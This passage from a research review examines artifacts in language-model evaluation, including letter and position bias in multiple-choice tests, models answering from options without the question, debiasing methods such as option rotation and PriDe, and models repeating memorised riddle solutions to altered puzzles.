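| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias, but in their table the large drop is mainly between the smallest model and the others. Averaged over the four columns, the gap Δ is 20.7 for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.4 for Qwen3-8B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. For direct answers without examples, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B.

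The 56.9-point gap arose when the correct answer moved from A to B in a prompt with five worked examples. Li and colleagues suspect that examples can add a bias if their answers favour certain letters. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) show that this influence can be strong. They made 1,000 questions and their options out of random words, so the content gave no clue and guessing would score 25%. They put the "correct" answer in the same slot in the examples and the test question, much as in the earlier experiment where every example's answer was (A). All 13 models averaged at least 40%, and some exceeded 95%.

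When the prompt had no examples, asking for reasoning reduced the gap for six of the eight models. DeepSeek-V4's gap fell from 8.1 points to 1.5, which suggests that the slot had not fixed its answers before it reasoned. GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points, and with five reasoned examples its gap was the largest of any model.

Reasoning also did not prevent large gaps in other languages. Li and colleagues tested 1,425 questions in each of four more languages, asking for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, 6.0 in Arabic and Japanese, and 4.1 in Spanish. DeepSeek-V4's stayed between 1.6 and 3.4 in all four, while Qwen3-32B's reached 29.5 in Arabic. Because Δ can't be negative, chance alone produces a positive gap. Four independent samples of this size at 80% accuracy would show a gap of about 2 points on average, and samples that share the same questions would show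 a smaller one. DeepSeek-V4's gaps may therefore be largely noise, but GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese is far too large to be noise, and Li and colleagues don't explain it.

They conclude that thinking models, their name for reasoning models, are "nearly immune to position bias". But they tested only two, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, both from the same developer, and they show the results in a graph without stating the size of the gaps. DeepSeek-V4's gap was already so small with ordinary step-by-step prompting that thinking could hardly reduce it, so the evidence of improvement on multiple-choice questions comes from DeepSeek-V3.2. Running GPT-5.2 or the Qwen3 models in thinking mode would have been a more demanding test, but they did not do this. Nowak and colleagues' results also give reason for caution. On their random-word questions, the reasoning model GPT-OSS cited the examples' answers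 in its chain of thought as grounds for its own.

Li and colleagues also placed the document containing the answer among 19 others and varied its position. In English, the gap between positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and at most 3.5 for the other models. Most models did best when the document was at the beginning or end, whereas on multiple-choice questions they generally did best when the correct option came first.

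### Why accuracy can hide a preference

A single score for position bias mixes how often a model changes its answer with where the changed answers go. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate the two exactly. Like Hanna and Feng, they rotate the options through all the places, which puts every option's text behind every letter once. If the model always picks the same text, its answers fall once on each letter. Only questions whose answers flip can make the totals uneven. It follows that

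spread of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew.

The spread is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among all answers. The positional skew is the same quantity for the flipping questions alone. Two invented models, each answering 100 four-option questions, show how different behaviour can give the same score:

| | Flips seldom, leans strongly | Flips often, leans mildly |
|---|---|---|
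| Questions that flip | 40 | 80 |
| Share of A in their answers | 55% | 40% |
| Share of B, C and D, each | 15% | 20% |
| Positional skew | 0.173 | 0.087 |
| Share of A in all answers | 37% | 37% |
| Spread | 0.069 | 0.069 |

Accuracy limits the flip rate. If a question's answer flips, at least one of the answers must be wrong, so with K options and average accuracy A, the flip rate can't exceed K(1 − A). A model that gets 95% of four-option questions right can flip on at most 20% of them, however strongly it prefers one letter when unsure. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 4%. A model that guesses at random has no preferred letter, yet it flips on about 98% of four-option questions. The flip rate is therefore most useful for detecting a letter preference when accuracy is moderate, and even then it should be read alongside the skew.

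Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that flip rate fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). Within a benchmark, flips were most common when the model's top two options had similar probabilities, which fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's suggestion and the earlier illustration of weak evidence. The skew instead followed the model's preference for particular letters.

The gap Δ that Li and colleagues measure has the same limitation. A question that the model gets right in every slot adds nothing to Δ, so a larger model can narrow the gap by answering more questions correctly, even if it still prefers certain slots. Hiding the question keeps the model from using what it knows about the answer. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy with the question hidden was 12.2% when the correct option came first and 65.0% when it came last. GPT-5.6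 chose each slot between 22% and 27% of the time, so not all recent models have a strong preference.

A correlation between accuracy and bias can also depend on very few models. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compared ten set-ups for checking answers to questions about videos and found a rank correlation of −0.954 between accuracy and excess choices of A. Most of that correlation came from the weakest model, and the capable models showed no trend.

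### Averaging over orders

The most direct remedy is to ask a question with the options in several orders and average the probability of each option's text. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give an example from a heavily compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B. When asked which items would be most useful at home in a power failure, the model answered A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when A was "flashlights and extra batteries". Averaged over the rotations, the flashlights had a 38% probability and the next option 24%. Each option had been A once, so averaging cancelled the preference for A and left the model's knowledge of the answer.

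On four benchmarks, averaging over four rotations of the options raised the uncompressed model's accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% and Qwen3-1.7B's from 67.4% to 71.2%. Some sensitivity to order remained. When Khan and colleagues compared rotations of the original list with rotations of the reversed list, 42% of the smaller model's answers differed with single orders, and 19% still differed after averaging.

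Rotating n options takes n runs per question. Using every possible order takes n! runs, which is 24 for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten. Ok and colleagues test a method that needs only two runs, one with the options in a given order and one with that order reversed, and multiplies the two probabilities of each option's text. With four options, reversal swaps the texts at A and D and those at B and C. This cancels a steady drift in preference from A to D, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones.

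### Estimating the letter preference and removing it

PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, avoids repeating every question. It uses the product described earlier, of a prior for the letter and a belief about the option's text, and assumes that the prior is similar across questions. The procedure is:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each in every rotation.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every text has appeared behind every letter, so the texts contribute equally to each average, and any difference between letters comes from the prior.
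3. Turn the averages back into probabilities that sum to 1, then average these over the sample to get one prior for each letter.
4. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale the results to sum to 1.

In an invented example with two options, a model gives A 86% and B 14% when Paris is at A, but A 27% and B 73% when Paris is at B. Averaging the logarithms is the same as taking the geometric mean, which is √(0.86 × 0.27) = 0.48 for A and √(0.14 × 0.73) = 0.32 for B. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the prior is 60% for A and 40% for B. If the model then gives A 55% and B 45% on a new question, dividing by the prior gives 0.55/0.60 = 0.92 for A and 0.45/0.40 = 1.13 for B. After rescaling, A has 45% and B has 55%, so the answer changes from A to B.

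With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs only 15% more calls to the model than asking each question once. It doesn't require the correct answers, but it does require the probability the model gives each option letter. Zheng and colleagues had to approximate these probabilities for gpt-3.5-turbo by sampling 100 answers per question. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) proposes another way to avoid permutations, using one statistical model to estimate both each language model's ability and its preference for each option position.

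Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with the reversal method on tests with at least three options:

| Method | Gap between best and worst slot | Pairs of models that change rank with order | Change in accuracy | Change in consistently wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and its reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
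| PriDe, then both orders | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe reduced the skew but barely changed the flip rate, so model rankings still depended on the order of the options. Combining an order with its reverse made answers flip less often, but partly because models chose the same wrong option each time. An evaluator who reported only the flip rate would mistake some of this consistency for improvement.

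### Shuffling in training and reading the text

Training on shuffled options can reduce the bias in the model itself. Khan and L fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 questions with shuffled options, and the share of test questions whose answer changed with the order fell from 25.8% to 7.2%. Fine-tuning on the same questions without shuffling lowered it to 11.4%, so most of the improvement came from learning the task and about 4 points came from shuffling. A design that gave every option the same position code and prevented the model from comparing one option's text with another's lowered the share to 0.5%, with nearly the same accuracy. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) applies the idea of training across different orders to models that write text, by rewarding them for choosing the same content in each order.

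Evaluators can also stop relying on letters. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that instruction-tuned models are more robust to reordering than their first-token probabilities suggest, and that evaluators should score the written answer. Nowak and colleagues put an identical dash before every option, ask for the full text of the answer, and use a small language model to match it to the closest option. This removes the letters but not the positions of the options. On ordinary benchmarks, the method cut the variance in accuracy across option orders to about a third, with a small loss of accuracy and about 3% more computing time. On the random-word questions, median accuracy fell by 12.5 to 52 points, to near chance for several models but only to around 50% for some.

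Telling a model to ignore the order does little. When Zheng and colleagues told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, its standard deviation across letters rose from 5.5 to 6.1.

### When models judge two answers

Developers often use one model to choose the better of two replies, and the order of the replies can affect the verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested eight models built for such choices and found position bias in all eight, although every prompt told them to ignore the order. It counted an effect as a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above 0.05, and thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10 barely changed how the biases ranked. An order effect can also be mistaken for another preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) isolates the order effect by putting the same reply in both slots. Its 50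 pairs for testing a preference for formatted text originally all put the formatted reply first, so it added 50 mirrored pairs and averaged the results. For the same cost, swapping the replies works better than asking again in the same order, though the difference may be small. In an earlier test that Didenko and colleagues describe, GPT-4's agreement score was 62.5% with swapping and 60.9% with repetition.

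## Why can models pick the right option without seeing the question?

Models can often pick the right option without seeing the question because the options contain clues. The correct option may stand out from the others, or a model may be able to rule out the others as false. Sometimes it can also infer the question from the options. Any of these can raise the score, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one a model used.

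### What counts as chance

A choices-only test shows a model the options but hides the question. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. Researchers often compare a model's score with the majority baseline, the score from always choosing the letter that is correct most often.

A preference for one letter can lift a score above the 25% expected from random guessing, even if the model ignores the text. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Llama 3.1 8B answered 8,128 Ukrainian legal questions from the options alone and scored 29.2%. It chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct 29% of the time. The score that letter preference alone would earn is each letter's share of the model's answers multiplied by its share of the correct answers, summed over all the letters. For Llama this gives 28.7%, so the text of the options contributed about half a point. For GPT-5.6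 the same calculation gives 25.0%, but the model scored 51.5%.

### First results with prompted models

Earlier tests that hid the question used classifiers trained on many examples of the task. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues showed that large language models need only 5 to 25 worked examples in the prompt. They tested four models on ARC (school science), MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of common sense). Accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The largest gain was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag. People wrote the correct answers in HellaSwag and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the correct answers.

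The researchers then tested three explanations. To check for memorised answers, they showed models the question with the correct answer's text beside all four letters, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models rarely beat the baseline, although this test would not detect a model that remembered the text of an answer but not its letter.

When the models judged each option separately, without the question, they did worse on ARC and MMLU than when they saw all four options together. This suggests that they were comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two models did better with separate options, as one would expect if the clue was in each option's style.

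Researchers had each model write a question to fit the answer options and then answer it. In a sample of Llama 2's correct answers on ARC, 43 of the invented questions were answerable, and 42% of those had the same meaning as the original.

### Do models rely on these clues when they can read the question?

*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tests whether models still rely on clues in the options when they can read the question, using a contrast set of 820 questions. The questions come in pairs that share the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but have different correct answers. A model that looked only at the options could not tell the two questions apart and would score about 50%. To avoid writing new questions, Balepur and Rudinger searched 7,611 existing ones for pairs in which each question's correct answer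 closely matched a wrong option of the other.

Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on the contrast set as on the original questions. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 with five examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that choices-only shortcuts were not the main reason for the models' rankings.

This is good evidence that no model relied on the clues far more than the others did. It is weaker evidence that the clues had no effect, because if all the models relied on them about equally, their accuracy could fall without changing their ranking.

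### What reasoning models write when the question is missing

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 newer models the answer choices without the questions, using 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level Super GPQA. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC in this choices-only test. Reasoning significantly raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With the question visible, it helped in 25 (the paper's introduction says 27). Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its choices-only accuracy only slightly.

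One of the researchers read 180 chains of thought from three models on ARC and found five strategies:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Recognising "need energy to survive" as a universal truth |
| Eliminating false options | Rejecting an option because spiders don't eat grass |
| Finding patterns | Noticing that three options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | Deciding that it must be about getting reliable results |
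| Using a shallow cue | Choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number |

They consider only the shallow cues clearly problematic, because the other strategies use the skills the questions were meant to test, or go beyond them. Shallow cues also worked less well on ARC, where the odds of a correct answer were about half as high when the chain of thought used one. On MMLU there was no clear difference.

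One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, the correct answer, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is also correct but belongs in a kitchen, Gemini chose the glass bottle, on the grounds that the other three all involve heating or preserving.

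The repair follows the standard exam-writing rule that all options should be of the same kind. But it only partly removed the cue, because one option still stood out, and it was now a wrong answer. A test full of such questions would penalise a model for using the cue, which is better than rewarding it but not neutral.

The best evidence for more sophisticated inference comes from the questions that models reconstructed. These matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU when the model chose the correct option, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong one.

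Much of that gap would appear even if the model chose an option first and then invented a question to fit it, because a question written for the correct option will often match the original, while one written for a wrong option can hardly ever do so. The figures therefore show that models can write a plausible question for a set of options, but not that they used that question to choose the answer.

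Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on whether the chains of thought were faithful. The models mostly gave the same answer with reasoning as without it, and GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had chosen more than 90% of the time. Post-hoc reasoning would pass both of these checks. In the third, more demanding check, they altered the options of 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct answer or inserting "banana", and the models always either mentioned the change or switched answers. But these changes are conspicuous, and models may be less likely to mention a subtle cue. The researchers treat the reasoning as "soft evidence", which seems about right.

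### Measuring how much the options help

Hiding the question shows what a model can do with the options alone, but a model that can read the question may also use the options to help answer it. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) measured this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. In one format, a model saw the question and options together and then reasoned. In another, it reasoned and wrote an answer without seeing any options. In a third, it reasoned about the question first, then saw the options and chose one.

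Their measure of exploitation starts from a model that gains nothing from the options except the chance to guess. Let A_FT be its accuracy in free text, and k the number of options. It answers a share A_FT of the questions from knowledge and guesses on the rest, so its expected multiple-choice accuracy is

A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k = 1/k + A_FT(k − 1)/k.

Exploitation is the amount by which the model's actual multiple-choice accuracy, A_MC, exceeds this:

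E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k.

Suppose a model scores 80% with four options and 60% in free text. Then E = (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Out of 100 questions, the model knows 60 and would guess 10 of the other 40 correctly by chance, which leaves 10 correct answers that neither knowledge nor chance explains.

The model may have got those ten answers by ruling out wrong options, which can take real knowledge of the subject. If it could rule out two on each of the 40 questions and guessed between the other two, it would get 20 right, which accounts for the full 80. It may also be easier to recognise an answer than to produce one, and a strict marking program may reject free-text answers that a person would accept. E measures how much the options help, and "exploitation" is a loaded name for it.

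Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered in free text, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. Reasoning models got some questions right only when they had the options, and choosing the option closest to their wrong free-text answer explained only about 23% of these.

Because A_MC can't exceed 1, E can't exceed (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% in free text, so with four options its E could be at most 0.17. This helps explain why several of the highest values belonged to small reasoning models. A strong model may have a low E only because its high free-text score leaves little room for improvement.

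Raman and colleagues also ran a choices-only test. Every reasoning model did better than every non-reasoning model, and the best, Qwen3 32B, beat random guessing by 13 points. These models differ in more than whether they reason, so the result is consistent with that of Balepur and colleagues, who compared each model with and without reasoning and found a weak effect. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* made the same kind of comparison and found that asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step raised its choices-only accuracy from 34.3% to 38.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

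Some of the other models scored below 25% when shown only the options. This happened mostly on tests adapted from free-text questions, for which researchers had collected wrong options from other models' mistakes. These wrong options may look more convincing to a model than the correct one.

### What "none of the above" changes

On an ordinary test, a model that rules out three of four options can choose the fourth without assessing it. If one of the four is "none of the above", the other three may all be wrong, so ruling out two of them doesn't show that the third is right. Raman and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" in 1/k of the questions, where k is the number of options, and replaced a random wrong answer in the rest. With four options, it was correct 25% of the time, so always choosing it would do no better than guessing. Because they shuffled the options,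 they worded it as "No other option is correct".

With the question hidden, this change brought most models' accuracy closer to chance and cut the reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.63% to 5.29%. Part of the reason is that reasoning models chose the new option 55.8% of the time, compared with 30.1% for the others. In their chains of thought, the reasoning models often treated the task as a trick question.

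When models could see the question, they used "none of the above" more sensibly. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 was right 85% of the time when it chose this option, but it did so in only 58% of the cases where it should have. Reasoning models typically scored 2 to 15 points lower when they worked on the question first and then chose from a list with this option than when they saw the ordinary options from the start. Both the order of the steps and the options had changed, so the drop can't be attributed to "none of the above" alone.

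A "none of the above" option also signals to the model that the answer may be missing. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage with five questions and one combined list of options, from which they had deleted the correct answers to two of the questions. The instructions allowed "none" as an answer, but the list did not include it. Qwen3-32B still chose an option for 99.3% of the questions whose answer was missing. When the researchers asked the same questions one at a time and included "none of these" among the options, the figure fell to 52.2%. It fell for all 11 models, but ten of them also rejected more questions that did have an answer. A test with "none of the above" therefore partly measures how a model reacts to that option, which is part of the template.

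### A flawed test or a real inference?

One reading is that success without the question shows a flaw in the test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) attributes this flaw to the multiple-choice format itself, because choosing among given answers is a different task from producing one.

Models may instead succeed by using the knowledge being tested. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) gives the example of a question whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it could infer that the question is probably about recycling, and then it would need to know what can be recycled. The paper counts a question as having a shortcut only if models choose correctly from the options and the question they infer does not match the original. On TruthfulQA, a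 test of common misconceptions, this criterion lowered the share of questions with apparent shortcuts from 83% to 6%. Removing the flagged questions from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

That 6% is probably too low. As with the reconstructed questions on ARC, a model can choose an option because of a cue and then write a question to match it, which the method would not count as a shortcut.

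One of the Ukrainian legal questions fits neither reading neatly. It asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", while a wrong option says "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code can recognise "minor" as the legal term without reading the question. This takes legal knowledge, but it does not show that a model can apply the law to the situation described.

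Whether a test has this problem depends largely on how its options are written. The same paper tested models on 1,655 Swiss law questions whose options only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% with the question hidden, close to chance.

Both interpretations can be true of the same test. A model that reconstructs a missing question has shown some ability, but its multiple-choice score may overstate how well it would answer a user who supplies no options. Only the shallow cues resemble template artifacts, because choosing the odd one out works the same way whatever the subject, while inferring a question about recycling depends on what the options say.

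### Do the remedies work?

Removing the questions that one model can answer without seeing them can leave many that other models still answer correctly from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter 11,990 legal questions down to the 8,128 mentioned earlier. Haiku then scored 20.4% on them without seeing the question, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions lowered Sonnet 4.6's blind accuracy from 38.6% to 16.8%, which is far below chance. The options therefore still contained a clue, because avoiding the ones Sonnet prefers would beat guessing.

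Adding harder wrong options doesn't reliably prevent this either. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while MMLU has four. After adjusting for the number of options, Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options alone than other models gained from MMLU's.

One recommendation is to have the model reason before it sees the options. The options then can't influence that reasoning, and with this procedure, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance. It works best for models that can choose a letter without reasoning further. Most reasoning models start reasoning again once they see the options, and can then use them as before. Models can also reach the correct answer in free text and then pick a wrong option. The reported rate of this error was 0.8% for Llama 3 8B and 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B.

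The most direct remedy is to remove the options and ask for free-text answers, but these are difficult to mark. In answer matching, the model writes an answer without seeing any options, and a second model compares it with a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that answer matching agrees with human marking better than multiple choice does, and that it significantly changes the rank of several models.

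Many multiple-choice questions, such as those that ask "which of the following" is true, make no sense without their options, so they can't be used in a free-text test. Raman and colleagues removed such questions from MMLU-Pro and had 7,130 of 12,032 left. A fair comparison of scores has to use the same questions in both formats. Switching to free text also doesn't remove artifacts that come from a question's sentence pattern, because the wording stays the same.

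Eltahir and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps marking simple. They combine the options of several questions about the same passage into one list, and the model has to match each question to its answer. With five four-option questions, each question has 20 candidates, including the correct answers to the other four questions. On a reading test called QuALITY, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 70.4% to 46.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with answers about unrelated passages, every model did at least as well as on the ordinary test, so the longer list alone did not cause the drop.

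In Eltahir and colleagues' tests the weakest models lost the most, whereas in Raman and colleagues' tests reasoning models gained the most from seeing options. The two methods measure different kinds of help. Eltahir and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to the lowest level, and their combined list still contains the correct answer. A strong model can recognise that answer among 20 candidates even if it could not have produced it unaided.

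## Do familiar phrasings call up a ready answer?

Familiar phrasings often call up a ready answer. Many models solve a well-known riddle, then give the same solution when a changed word has made it wrong. The evidence for this effect is good when models can recite the riddle and much weaker when only the grammar is familiar. Some models make this mistake far less often than others.

A model can arrive at such an answer in at least three ways. It may recall a text from its training and repeat the solution. It may apply a default, a rule that usually works for questions of that kind, such as walking to places nearby. Or it may misread the person's intent by taking the unusual detail for a typing error or a trick. All three can produce the same wrong answer, so telling them apart requires evidence other than accuracy. Recall should be strongest for texts the model can recite, and use of a default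 should vary with whatever cue the rule depends on. Misread intent should sometimes be visible in the chain of thought.

### Sentence patterns

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether grammar can call up an answer. They define a syntactic template as a frequent sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, participle in "Where is Paris located?" A template t is "spuriously predictive" of a subject area d if it is much more common there than in the training data as a whole:

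P(t | d) ≫ P(t).

If nearly all training questions with this pattern were about countries, a model could learn to name a country whenever it met the pattern. To detect this, the researchers wrote each question in five ways:

| Condition | Example | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Original | Original |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Kept | Kept |
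| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Kept | Broken |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Kept | Broken |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Changed | Kept |

A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" may be following the grammar or just linking Paris with France. To tell which, Shaib and colleagues also put the same names into a template from another subject area. The model should still give the same answer there if it has memorised the link between the names, but not if it relies on a link between grammar and subject.

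They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia, with one template for each kind of fact. The instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter version then gave the correct name at these rates:

| Condition | Template from the same subject area | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.93 | 0.56 |
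| Disfluent | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing words with their opposites made no more difference than replacing them with synonyms, and the smaller models behaved similarly. But the model got only 13% of the nonsense sentences right, even though they also kept the grammar, so grammar alone was not enough. The synonym and antonym versions replaced only key words, so the unchanged words may have caused much of the effect.

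The training sentences also made the template unusually informative. Shaib and colleagues worded every fact vaguely to avoid hinting at the subject. For instance, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country. A film could have such an association with a genre, a director or a country, so the template was the best clue to which one the experimenters wanted, and it was sensible for a model to rely on it. The experiment shows that models can learn to tie grammar to a subject, but not how often they learn to do so from ordinary training data.

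The results for models as released are mixed. Shaib and colleagues used questions from FlanV2, a training set that puts many items into a fixed stock of templates. In one task, the models judged whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 in templates they classed as "in-domain" and 0.48 in the others. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 in both cases.

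The way Shaib and colleagues sorted the templates makes such a gap likely whatever its cause. For each item, they counted a template as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with the exact wording, and as cross-domain if it had not. A model that gets an item wrong in one wording will often get it wrong again when some words are replaced with synonyms. The scores also seem to rest on few items, since all four of Llama 4 Maverick's in-domain figures on this task are multiples of one sixth. OLMo 2 is the only one of these models known to have trained on the data, and Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative. They tested no reasoning models. They also report that added sentence patterns can lower refusal rates, which matters for safety tests.

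### Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. This is possible because Friday is his horse's name. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 riddles in this way, keeping the structure and length but removing the trick. They asked nine models the original and altered versions, 60 questions in all, ten times each, requesting one answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 people six questions each.

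To measure recall, the researchers showed each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The last column gives the share each model completed almost exactly.

| | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Riddles recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
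| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

When models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick 90.8% of the time. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recitation cut the odds of a correct answer to the altered version by about a quarter, which would lower a model's accuracy from 50% to about 43%. A general habit of looking for tricks would not by itself produce this difference between riddles, so the difference is good evidence of recall.

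Models may also misread the intent of the question. The more famous a riddle is, the more reasonable it is to suspect that someone has mistyped it. Some of the altered questions are also strange to ask, such as how a girl is using a book when she is holding it open and reading it. And "How is this possible?" implies that something needs explaining. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that looking for tricks is rational if nearly all riddles in the training data have them. They reply that a model doing this still fails to check whether the current question needs a trick. The human score of 80.5% supports their reply, because it means that people can find a plain answer to most of the altered questions.

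The human scores don't show that people resist familiar phrasing, though. The researchers excluded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining answers came from people who had no memorised solution to resist.

Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered ones, while Opus did so in 78%. Knowing the original riddle therefore does not force a model to repeat its solution. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model had a thinking mode enabled, so these results provide little evidence about what happens after a long chain of thought.

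### Does reasoning help with altered puzzles?

Two earlier studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. In one, *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, changing constraints or numbers so that the usual solution no longer worked. Leading models were close to perfect on the originals. On the variants, the reasoning model o3 solved 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Between o3 and GPT-4o, o3 alone solved 48 variants and GPT-4o alone solved 3, a difference far too large to be chance.

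Some of these variants replace the original trick with a new one instead of removing it. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot day in heavy rain, with no bridge, and doesn't get its fur wet. The stock answer is that the river is frozen, and the intended answer is apparently that the dog has no fur. A model can get this question wrong without recalling the stock answer. The researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended questions to limit the possible answers, in this case by asking whether a frozen river or a bald dog is more likely.

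Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that reasoning did harm more often than it helped. One of their 80 altered puzzles is based on the problem behind the Fibonacci sequence, which is to work out how many rabbits a breeding pair will produce. In the new version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the number never grows. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and calculated the Fibonacci numbers. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a model treated the statement as a typo.

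The researchers could switch the thinking mode on and off for several models. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so models with thinking off still wrote a short chain of thought before answering. The table gives the share of puzzles solved.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
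| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

The models usually recognized the altered condition. A judging model that read the opening paragraphs of each response found that Qwen3-32B had recognized it 96% of the time with thinking on. The rabbit and Tower of Hanoi responses are therefore the clearest cases of misread intent, in which the model recognized the altered wording but treated it as unintended. Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern in altered mathematics problems.

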